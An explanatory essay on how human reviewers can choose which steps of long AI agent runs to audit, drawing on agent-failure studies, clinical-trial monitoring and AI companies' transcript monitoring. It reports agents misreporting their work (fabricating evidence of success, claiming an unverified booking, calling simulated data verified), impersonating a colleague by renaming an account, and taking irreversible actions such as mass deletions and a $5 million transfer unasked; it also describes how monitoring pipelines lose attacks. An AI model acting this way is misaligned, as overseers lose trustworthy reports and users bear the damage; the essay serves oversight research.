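Irreversible steps seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. It found that 0.8% of the calls, such as emails to customers, appeared irreversible. At that rate, a 300-step run would contain two or three irreversible steps, few enough for a person to read them all. But Claude judged each call in isolation, and nearly half came from software engineering. An agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share of irreversible steps.

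An example from Wang and colleagues shows how few steps in a run may matter. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Alex Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log has 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who read five of the 98 actions at random would have a 10% chance of seeing at least one of these two. Under a rule to read every change to a shared system, the reviewer would see both.

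A reviewer needs context to understand those two steps. The message by itself is an ordinary question to a colleague, and the reviewer has to know who received it to see the mistake. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to how the steps connect, including the agent's belief that it had asked the right person and its failure to stop and check.

### Decisions that change nothing outside the run

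In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, no action touched a shared or third-party system. Most of those agents were answering questions, and the harm was at most a wrong answer. A reviewer who checked only payments and deletions would have nothing to check in such runs, so the reviewer also needs to check the decisions that the rest of the task depends on.

AgentMonBench, the set of test cases by Sun and colleagues, classifies an agent's decisions by how serious they are. The most serious are those the agent *must* disclose. They violate an explicit constraint, change the meaning of the task or the evidence it may use, risk substantial rework or wrong attribution, or would probably have changed the user's choice. Decisions *worth* disclosing are easier to revise but still affect things like scope, quality or cost. In one case, an agent added training data that raised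 a classifier's accuracy from 71.67% to 75%, but some of the added examples were altered copies of the test data.

One part of AgentMonBench uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Reviewers had to find the decision at issue, and two independent human reviews agreed on which one it was in 93 cases. Grading its seriousness seems harder, since people who checked a language model's draft labels changed the category in 25 of 100.

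Eight language models did much worse, even though they were told that every session contained such a decision. Their average scores for matching the reference decision ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three models and found that the necessary evidence had been in view every time.

False alarms were common when the models also had to judge sessions without such a decision. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that contained one and 88% of those that didn't, which is hardly better than flagging everything. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions with such a decision and 36% of those without. Grouping the evidence by activity improved its rates to 54% and 16%. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

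A team can list the important decisions before the run, as clinical trial teams do, so that the reviewer knows what to look for and doesn't have to work it out while reading hundreds of steps. For a data analysis, the list might include which records to exclude, how to measure success and which version of the data to use.

### A rule for ranking steps

Suppose a step has probability *p* of being faulty, and finding the fault would avoid a loss *L*. With a reviewer sensitivity of *s* and a reading time of *t* minutes, the expected loss avoided per minute of reading is

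score = *p* × *L* × *s* / *t*

Reading the highest-scoring steps first avoids the most loss in a limited time, apart from small adjustments when the last step doesn't fit in the time left. The avoidable loss is only the damage that someone can still prevent or repair. It should include the step's later consequences, because an early irreversible action can limit which later corrections are possible, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out.

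The table uses invented values, where a loss of 1 is the harm done by a bad file edit. It leaves out *s*, which doesn't affect the order if it is the same for every step.

| Step | Chance of error | Avoidable loss | Minutes to read | Score before sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.2% | 500 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Permission change | 0.5% | 100 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Decision to exclude records | 5% | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |
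| Message to a customer | 1% | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| File edit | 2% | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Deletion without a backup, read the next day | 0.5% | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The payment is ten times less likely to be wrong than the edit and takes three times as long to read, but its score is about 17 times as high. If an agent makes ten payments and several hundred edits in a day, a reviewer with one hour should read all ten payments and then 30 edits. This would find about half as many faults as reading 60 edits, but would avoid almost nine times as much loss. The number of faults found is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's work.

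The deletion scores zero because the review comes too late. But if finding it would expose a habit that the team can correct, and the correction would avoid later losses of 60, the deletion scores 0.15.

### When the guesses are wrong

Most of these values will be guesses. If 0.2% of payments contain an error, even a perfect reviewer would need to read about 1,500 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, by the detection formula in the previous section. Few teams will have that many payments before they have to choose which steps to audit.

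Steps with very different scores can keep their order despite large errors in the estimates. If only one estimate is wrong, the payment still ranks above the edit unless the payment's true chance of error is below 0.012% or its true avoidable loss is below 30. Either estimate could be ten times too high without reversing the order. If both are ten times too high, the payment's score drops to 0.0033, a sixth of the edit's.

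Small gaps between steps mean little, since the payment would tie with the permission change if it took four minutes to read instead of three. Sorting steps into a few broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, makes more sense than arguing over the order within a band.

Sensitivity can also differ between steps. If reviewers caught 75% of faulty edits but only 8% of faulty payments, the payment's lead over the edit would shrink from a factor of 17 to less than 2. Dissanayake and colleagues found the same gap between their easiest and hardest tasks. With a gap that large, the team would gain more from making payments easier to check, for instance by showing the invoice beside the transfer, than from reading more of them.

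### Measuring a rate calls for a different choice

A team that wants to estimate how often its agent goes wrong should instead use the standard rule, Neyman allocation. The team divides the steps into groups and reads a number from each group in proportion to *N* × *σ*, where *N* is the number of steps in the group and *σ* is their standard deviation. For steps that are either faulty or sound, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of the group's steps that are faulty. If reading times differ between groups, the team also divides each group's figure by √*t*, where *t* is the average time to read a step in that group. Large and varied groups get more reading because they contribute most of the uncertainty about the overall rate.

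Suppose an agent has made 9,900 file edits and 100 payments, with the error rates and reading times in the table, and a reviewer has 300 minutes. The reviewer should read about 297 edits and one payment to measure the overall error rate, but all 100 payments and no edits to prevent losses.

Neither sample can replace the other, because checking the 297 edits protects almost no money and checking the 100 payments gives no information about the edits. If the team used the payments' error rate as the agent's overall error rate, it would expect errors in 0.2% of steps, when the true figure is about 2%.

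The two approaches select more similar steps if the team wants to estimate the total loss from errors rather than the number of errors. The standard deviation then includes the size of the loss, which is 500 times larger for a payment than for an edit. Here, Neyman allocation would assign the reviewer 79 edits and about three quarters of the payments.

### Actions that never happened

The ranking can't include omitted actions, which leave no step to score, much like the adverse events that some sites in ADAMON never reported.

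Agents may omit required safety actions more often than they take forbidden ones. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding runs that had passed their functional tests. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs omitted a required safety action, and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the shares were 45.60% and 33.52%. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" function to a login page but did not add a check to reject expired sessions, so an old session could stay usable for too long.

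The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model assigned the labels and the tasks came from a benchmark that tests for security flaws. The distinction also depends partly on wording, since "left out the expiry check" and "wrote an insecure login" can describe the same code. But a reviewer would only think of the second description if they knew the check should exist.

Finding omissions in a complete record is hard. Feng and colleagues built a test set of 240 trajectories, half of which were missing required actions, 2.83 on average. The best existing model found 48.97% of the missing actions, and no existing model got the complete list right in more than 10% of cases. A model trained for the task found 57.52%. Models did worse when an action had become required early in the run. Two experienced engineers agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases before discussing their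 differences.

Reviewers can find more faults by starting from the critical steps and checking what should happen before and after each one. An agent should check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund, and *trajectory-judge* (2026) counts a refund without that check as a fault even if the final answer is right. An agent that decrypts a backup should delete the decrypted copy once it has finished with it.

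The other remedy is to compare the final state with what the task required. *ACCORD* (2026) describes an agent told to delete a payment card from several applications. The agent deleted the card from one and assumed that no other application had stored it. A reviewer who read only that step would pass it, because the deletion was correct, but checking the other applications would reveal the failure.

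Software can do part of this comparison, but only for duties that someone has written down as sufficiently precise rules. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a program that does this for assistants in cars. It estimates the state of the car after the agent's proposed actions and finds every window, seat or destination that would break a rule. It then lists the actions that are needed to fix these violations and that the agent has not already taken or proposed.

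The comparison has to use the real state, not the agent's account of it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported booking two flights and entering them in the user's calendar. The agent had never verified the booking, but the calendar entries existed and included a reservation number, so someone who checked only the calendar might have believed the flights were booked.

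Reviewers can rank checks of required end states alongside steps. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a decrypted file is still there, removing it would avoid a loss of 20, and checking takes half a minute. The check then scores 2 before accounting for sensitivity, which is six times the payment's score. Many end-state checks are just as quick, but they can't replace reading the steps, because some harm leaves no trace in the final state. For example, an agent might copy customer data to an outside address and then delete the local copy. Reviewers also need a record of the state before the run to notice unwanted changes, such as the renamed account in the company chat.

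### Review before the action or after it

Checking an irreversible step can prevent the most loss just before the agent acts. In one simulated task in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting every document in a folder, and the agent carried it out without asking. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million, which failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

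A person can stop such an action only if the request for approval shows why it is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice data.

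They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
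| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers did clearly better with the full log than with the short description. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With each version, reviewers let through 7 of the 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps. They would probably miss more in practice, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

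Reviewers catch more unsafe requests per minute with the short description than with the consequence screen, because they decide in half the time. That speed would matter if a reviewer had hundreds of requests. With only two or three irreversible steps in a run, the consequence screen's extra 17 seconds per step add up to less than a minute. Asking for approval at every step would take much more of the reviewer's time and, as Turan's simulations suggest, tire them before the dangerous request arrives.

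The approval also has to apply to exactly what the reviewer saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) treats merging code into a protected branch as the irreversible step. The software waits while a reviewer examines the changes and the test results, then ties the approval to that evidence, the version of the rules and the path the program took. Without this link, an agent could alter the code after the reviewer approves it and still merge it.

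Review after the run is still useful for anything that someone can undo, but some losses become harder to avoid with time. If a bank can recall a payment on the same day but usually not later, the avoidable loss might fall from 500 to 50 overnight, and the payment's score from 0.33 to 0.03. An auditor who starts in the afternoon should therefore review that day's payments first and a decision about excluded records later, because the team can reverse that decision just as easily tomorrow if nobody has used the results.

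## Choosing steps by where errors enter and spread

Ranking steps by the harm an error would do requires estimating how likely an error is at each step, and that estimate is usually a guess. Knowing where a step falls in the run might improve it. Several research groups traced failed runs back to the step where they went wrong, and two of them found that this step came early in the run, long before the failure became visible.

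### Where failed runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from two public collections. Most were attempts by small teams of agents to answer questions using web searches and code. For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole record and filled in a 38-field form. It had to identify the origin, defined as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom, defined as the step where the team gave its wrong answer or the run ended.

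In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The median gap from origin to symptom was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps. In a run of 300 steps, these proportions would put the origin near step 54 and the symptom about 200 steps later. But they may not hold in runs that long, because 59 of the 88 runs came from a system whose median run was only nine steps. In a fifth of those short runs, the agent in charge gave its team the wrong task at the outset, which moves the median origin closer to the start.

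Wang and colleagues have no measure of human agreement with these annotations, but they compared them with the decisive steps that people had already marked, meaning those whose correction would have avoided the failure. The step that the model marked as the origin was the decisive step in 40 runs, came before it in 37, by a median of three steps, and came after it in 11. In those 11 runs, this was mostly because the agents had repaired the error that people had marked and a different one caused the failure. The human labels would therefore probably give a somewhat later median than 0.18.

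In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied many more runs, 1,794 in total, in which coding agents worked through a command line. Of these, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels. They marked the decisive error, the point of lock-in (after which the agent never got back on course), and the first visible sign of failure.

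| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | About 12 |
| First visible sign | About 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one of these runs, an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to enter the repository's directory. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong place and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

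The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was only one step, although the table suggests a gap of five. Lock-in describes agents working without human intervention, so a person who noticed the error might still have sent the agent back to correct it. The agents used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and solved between 19% and 45% of their tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Stronger agents may go wrong at other points.

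Failures do not start early in every dataset. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people label 486 failed runs, 400 from customer service and 86 from coding, and found that the error responsible for the failure often came in the middle of the run or later. They attribute this to the agents questioning the customer or exploring the code before making the decisions that mattered.

The error's origin may therefore depend more on when the agent first commits itself to something than on a fixed fraction of the run. This fits the data from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the most common cause, in 30.7% of failed runs, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings. To find the origin, a reviewer should look for the first steps that rely on such an assumption, wherever they occur in the run.

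### Why early origins don't make early steps riskier

All these positions come from failed runs, so they don't give the overall error rate of early steps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at every step. More steps build on an early error, so it may be more likely to ruin the run. Most failures would then start at early steps, despite the constant error rate. The bias could also go the other way, because an agent has more time to repair an early error. Among the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues collected, 71% recovered from at least one error, and the medians in the table exclude those errors.

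Marking the *earliest* fault also favours early positions. If two fatal errors fall at random points in a run, the earlier one lies on average a third of the way through, and with three errors, a quarter. In 26 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent agent fault that contributed to the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows a similar convention, looking for the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run.

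Labels for successful runs help avoid the first of these problems. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs, including successful ones, with labels for every step in the software and computer-use tasks. The position of the first mistake varied so much across the test set that no fixed position would be a good guess for where it occurs.

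Whether the previous step was wrong was a much better predictor of an error. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that errors spread, though some of the difference may come from hard tasks, on which an agent makes many unrelated mistakes. Under either explanation, a reviewer who finds a faulty step should read the neighbouring ones too.

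A team that suspects its agent makes more errors in early steps can group the steps in its random sample by position and compare error rates. Until then, published findings on where errors originate are a weak reason to assign early steps a higher chance of error in the ranking.

### Reading the end, the start or backwards

An auditor who checks only the last few steps can miss the failure, even though those steps contain the result. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the final step looked correct on its own. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at or after lock-in, so the last steps can also be misleading.

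Even an obvious problem at the end of a run may be little help in finding its cause. In one 49-step customer-service run that Qi and colleagues describe, a traveller wanted to change a flight booking and asked about an upgrade, with a budget of $200. Towards the end, the agent tried one payment after another and then handed the traveller to a human colleague. Someone who read only the last ten steps would conclude that the agent couldn't handle payments.

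The agent caused the problem at step 25 by offering to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules required the same cabin class for the whole reservation. When the agent entered the change, the system priced both flights as business class. The $725 total was more than the customer's gift card held, so the payments failed.

A reviewer who read only the start would also have missed this. The first 20 steps contain an ignored time preference at step 9 and a forgotten $30 insurance fee at step 13, but neither caused the failure. Such harmless errors are common. In a sample of 50 failed runs from other collections, Qi and colleagues counted 7.62 errors per run, and the agents later repaired 61.9% of those that hadn't decided the outcome. A reviewer who starts at the beginning therefore has to judge many errors that don't matter. New errors also appear late in a run. Of the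 mistakes that Rahman and colleagues found in the last third of a run, 39% were new rather than consequences of earlier ones.

Tracing back from the symptom avoids much of this reading. The reviewer identifies the wrong value or belief and finds the step that supplied it. If that step's inputs were also wrong, the reviewer goes back to where they came from. The search ends at a step that produced a wrong result from correct inputs.

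*DeFA* (2026), which has a language model do this, gives an example. A team of agents gave a wrong count at step 19. The count came from a comparison of two film rankings at step 16, which used a table an agent had retrieved at step 12. The method placed the fault in the comparison, matching the human label. A person could reach the same conclusion by reading those three steps. In the airline case, following the path from the handover to the failed payments, the booking change and the offer means reading about five steps and checking the airline's rules.

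Wang and colleagues counted a median of five links between origin and symptom. To follow a path of that length, a reviewer would have to read at least six steps, however long the run was. The reviewer would need to read more than that in practice, because they have to search for each link, while the annotating model had read the whole run before it described the path. If finding each link meant opening five steps, the total would be 26 steps, less than a tenth of a 300-step run.

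*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls manual tracing of long trajectories "prohibitively expensive" and prone to inconsistency. There is good evidence of the inconsistency. When Qi and colleagues gave 110 failed coding runs to three annotators each, no two annotators chose the same step in 24 of the runs, although they had the details of the failed tests and suggestions from three language models. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the path. A reviewer who picks the right link nine times out of ten would reach the end of a five-link path only 59% of the time without backtracking.

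A language model can help an auditor choose which steps to read. Of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested, the best identified the exact step of the first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in about half of the runs of each type, so reading its suggested step and the three steps on either side would cover the first mistake about half the time. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. Newer models may do better on both tests.

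Some failures have no single origin. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no turning point. Tracing also needs a symptom to start from, such as a complaint, a failed test or a missing file, so it can't help with a run that looks fine to everyone.

For such runs, a reviewer can look for contradictions between the agent's assumptions and its tool outputs. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, and in nearly half of those runs the evidence was already there when the error entered. The agents rarely acted on it. In one run, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

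The 72% is probably higher than a reviewer should expect to find. The annotating model was told that every run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to notice. Successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, which a reviewer would spend time checking without finding an error.

### How BRA-Audit places its checks

Tracing back explains a failure after it has happened. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, try to stop an error from spreading while the work is still going on. Their method is for teams of agents that use each other's results, with a language model as the auditor. Before each round of work, a program decides where to place a limited number of checks:

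1. It draws a dependency graph of the work so far. Each message, tool result or intermediate result is a point in the graph, with an arrow to every later item that uses it.
2. It gives each item a weight, which is the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of items that depend on it directly or indirectly. The item itself is included in that number.
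3. It calculates the unchecked exposure of each item by adding its own weight to the weights of all earlier items that can reach it without passing through a check. The sum over all items is the cumulative unchecked exposure.
4. It finds the single check that would reduce this sum the most, places it, recalculates and repeats until the budget is used up. Computer scientists call this a greedy method, because it takes the best next choice without planning further ahead.

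During the round, the auditor reads everything that led to a checkpoint since the previous checks. If it finds a problem, the system undoes and repeats the affected work before continuing.

Suppose ten steps form a chain in which each step uses only the result of the one before, and all of them were last audited one round ago. A step's weight is the number of steps that depend on it, counting itself, so step 1 has a weight of 10, step 2 has a weight of 9, and so on down to 1 for step 10. Without any check, a step's weight counts towards its own exposure and that of every later step. Step 1 therefore contributes 10 × 10 = 100 units, step 2 contributes 9 × 9 = 81, and the whole chain adds up to 385.

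A check at step 4 keeps the weights of the first four steps, 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34, from reaching the six later steps, which removes 34 × 6 = 204 units. A check at step 5 removes 40 × 5 = 200, so the program chooses step 4. In a very long chain, the best place for a single check is about 42% of the way through.

With a budget of two checks, the program would add one at step 7, leaving 136 units. Checking steps 3 and 6 instead would leave only 124, but the greedy method cannot choose that pair because it has already placed the first check at step 4.

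Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the method on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which 4 to 16 agents coordinate on tasks such as choosing a leader. They instructed a fifth of the agents to feed false information to the others.

| Condition on AgentsNet | Score | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no audit | 0.82 | 26,700 |
| Attack, no audit | 0.44 | 39,500 |
| Attack, BRA-Audit | 0.82 | 54,500 |
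| Attack, PeerGuard (agents inspect each other every round) | 0.84 | 65,800 |

Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, so counting them measures how much computing a system uses. BRA-Audit returned the score to its normal level with 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard, but twice as many as the undisturbed system.

Most of the benefit seems to come from having checks at all, because random placement did nearly as well. On a set of 150 reasoning questions, accuracy under attack rose from 39% to 82% with randomly placed checks and to 86% with the same share of checks placed by exposure, so random placement achieved about 91% of the improvement. On a research task, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.82 with random placement and to 0.90 with BRA-Audit, so random placement achieved about 85% of the improvement.

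More checks also brought more false alarms. With checks at 40% of the possible points, the auditor flagged 4.7% of harmless reasoning runs and 6.0% of harmless research runs. With checks at every point, the rates were 12% and 16%.

### What changes when the auditor is a person

The budget in BRA-Audit limits how often the program calls the auditor, and each call covers everything since the previous check. In a 10-step chain with checks at steps 4 and 10, the auditor reads steps 1 to 4 and then steps 5 to 10. The method always checks the final result, so a human auditor of a 300-step chain would read all 300 steps, regardless of the number of checks. In a graph with branches, the auditor may read some steps more than once.

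For a person, the cost is closer to the number of steps read than to the number of calls. Counting it this way changes the order of the checks in the ten-step chain:

| Step checked | Exposure removed | Steps to read | Exposure removed per step read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 152 | 2 | 76 |
| 4 | 204 | 4 | 51 |
| 5 | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| 7 | 147 | 7 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Step 4 is the best choice for an auditor with one call, but a person with little time removes the most exposure per step by reading step 1. The weight doesn't include the chance of an error or the harm it would do, so an irreversible payment in the last step would count for almost nothing.

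The weight is less informative when only one agent does the work. The time since the last audit is measured per agent, so it is the same for every step of a single-agent run and can't help to choose between them. On AgentsNet, this was the more useful half of the weight: removing it lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.76, while removing the number of dependent items lowered it only to 0.79. One likely reason is that the same agents stayed corrupted throughout a test, so it helped to return to those the auditor hadn't visited for a while.

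A single agent's steps also rarely form a chain. The agent usually keeps its earlier messages in its context, so step 9 can use something from step 2 without going through step 4. If every step depends on all the earlier ones, a check at step 4 removes only 42 units of exposure by the same formula, and the best single check is at step 1.

A human reviewer can still use the number of dependent steps to estimate avoidable loss in the previous section's ranking. Suppose an agent chooses a date format early in a run, 200 later steps rely on it, and each wasted step counts as a tenth of the loss from a bad file edit, the unit used in that section. A reviewer who finds a wrong format after ten of those steps prevents the other 190 from being wasted, so the avoidable loss is 19. With a 5% chance of error and two minutes of reading, the step scores 0.48 before sensitivity, compared with 0.33 for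 the payment. A reviewer who finds the error after the run can still prevent someone from using the wrong result, but the 200 steps are already wasted. The best time to read an agent's plan and first assumptions is therefore soon after it commits to them, even if the rest of the audit waits until the run has ended.

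## Choosing steps by automated flags, and sampling what was not flagged

An automated monitor can score every step of every run, which no human reviewer has time to do. Reviewers can then read only the steps it flags. How well this works depends on how many faults are in the unflagged steps, and reviewers can't know that if they never read any of them. Clinical researchers had the same gap in their knowledge about hospitals until a British study, TEMPER, sent people to some that had shown few or no warning signs.

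### Warning signs at trial sites

*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports on TEMPER, which covered three cancer trials with more than 100 sites each. The trial teams already used central data to decide which sites to visit, with 10 to 17 warning signs, called triggers, per trial. One trigger fired when a site had returned fewer than 80% of its forms and more than 20 were outstanding. Others fired when a site was slow to answer queries, broke the protocol or reported unusually many or few serious adverse events. Staff could also add a "general concern" about a site, for example after a worrying contact with it. The teams reviewed the sites' trigger scores every three to six months and usually chose the highest-scoring sites to visit.

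For each triggered site, a program proposed an "untriggered" site from the same trial with a similar number of patients, a similar time since its first patient joined, and as low a trigger score as possible. The average score was 4.0 at the triggered sites and 0.8 at the untriggered sites. Monitors visited 42 such pairs between 2013 and 2016, planned the same checks at both sites, and graded what they found. The table counts only findings the trial team didn't already know about. A critical finding is a problem that could seriously harm patients or cast doubt on key data, and a major finding is one grade below critical.

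| Sites with at least one new finding | Triggered | Untriggered | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Major or critical, without re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Major or critical, without any consent findings | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
| Critical | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The monitors found serious problems at 37 of the 42 triggered sites and 34 of the 42 untriggered sites. If they had visited only the triggered sites, they might reasonably have concluded that the triggers worked. A high rate of problems at flagged sites is little evidence that the flags work unless the rate at unflagged sites is also known.

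Re-consent findings explain much of the disappointing first row. When new safety information about a drug appears, a site may have to ask its patients to sign a new consent form, and many sites did this late or not at all. These lapses were so common everywhere that they hid the triggers' ability to predict other problems. The second row leaves out re-consent findings, as recommended before anyone looked at the results by a committee that didn't know which visits were triggered. It is therefore probably the better measure of how useful the triggers were, since the analysis wasn't devised afterwards to rescue the study. An audit team should likewise count an agent's faults by type, because a common and fairly harmless fault can hide whether a monitor finds the serious ones.

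Among individual triggers, only slow answers to queries, protocol breaches and general concern showed even a modest link with serious findings, and Stenning and colleagues did not correct for testing so many triggers. Poor return of forms and high recruitment were common reasons for a visit, but neither clearly predicted serious findings. Some triggers fired too rarely to judge.

*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) calculates from the second row that triggers identified 59% of the sites with a serious finding. That figure covers only the visited sites, half of which were triggered by design. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2020) reports that these trials typically visited fewer than 10% of their sites in a year. If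 triggers select 10% of all sites and the rates in the second row hold, the selected sites would include only about 14% of those with a serious finding, compared with 10% if sites were chosen at random.

The 2021 review covers 30 reports on methods for spotting problem sites from central data. Twenty-one assessed how well a method worked, but nine of those gave no information on which sites really had problems. For another method, inspections had established whether a site had problems for only 21 of 413 sites. TEMPER was the only prospective, controlled study of whether such a method picks the right sites for monitors to visit. The review concludes that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use.

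### What a check from a distance can find

Central checks can find problems that a visitor to one site would miss. In one trial, they exposed fabricated data on 438 patients that site visits had overlooked. Someone who invents a patient can also invent the patient's file, so a visitor who compares the form with the file will find that they agree. But invented values often differ from those at other sites, for example by varying too little, and a statistician who compares all sites can notice this.

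Results for detecting fabrication vary. Cragg and colleagues' 2021 review reports on two methods tested on false data that researchers had planted with help from physicians. One found six of seven sites with fabricated data in its best scenario, and the other found one of three. On real data from a trial with a known fraud, some versions of a third method always flagged the fraudulent site and wrongly flagged 2% of the others.

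Many ordinary errors can't be detected remotely because the wrong value looks normal. Yamada, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring*, followed eight patients at one Japanese site in a trial for a blocked artery in the eye. Of 973 critical values, 53 needed correction. A data manager with only the trial forms could have detected 19 of these errors, such as typing mistakes and entries that contradicted each other. Finding the other 34 required the patients' records. The data manager also could not have detected a mistake in confirming a patient's eligibility.

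A second monitor worked remotely from photographs of the records and could have detected all 53 errors, so access to the records mattered more than being at the hospital. The study covered only eight patients from one site, so the exact proportions mean little, but the reason for the difference applies more widely. A monitor that reads only an agent's trajectory is in the data manager's position. A program can copy the agent's files for it with almost no effort, whereas hospital staff spent an average of 26.5 minutes per patient visit photographing records.

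Staff failed to photograph one record, of an unscheduled visit, and the remote monitor didn't notice it was missing because the list of expected documents was based on the planned visits. Giving a monitor more evidence doesn't help if it can't tell that a piece is missing.

After TEMPER, Cragg and colleagues asked how many of its 312 major and critical findings a trial team could have prevented or detected without a visit. Three of them proposed 56 central checks and process changes, and 87 trial staff rated how feasible these were. Cragg and colleagues concluded that a team could in theory have prevented or detected 306 of the findings, or 98%. This is a best case, because nobody tried the checks or added up their cost, and only 19% of the people invited to rate them replied.

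A simple log of which patients had signed the new consent form could have addressed 163 findings, more than half of the total. When one type of fault is that common and easy to define, adding a rule for it is better than making the general monitor more sophisticated. For an agent, such a rule might check that the tests ran after the last code change.

### How AI companies use flags

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies check the agents their own staff use. After an agent has acted, a separate AI model reads the transcript of the run and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged cases and decide how to respond. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about this kind of monitoring.

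People read very few of the transcripts that AI companies monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures from the companies' own reports. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Automated filtering and AI-written summaries then reduce these to about 50 that people review. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's account from March 2026 implies that it escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding trajectories for review.

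These shares don't show whether the monitoring is good. Fifty transcripts a week could be enough if the filters reliably kept the worst cases, but not if they discarded them. Both companies test their monitors by writing synthetic attacks, transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action they fear, and checking whether the monitors flag them. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the later filters keep them so that they reach a person.

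Each stage can miss some attacks. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' transcripts, the monitor flags 80% of the attacks in them, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of the attacks they read. Reviewers would then recognise only about 25% of all attacks, although the company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 80%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

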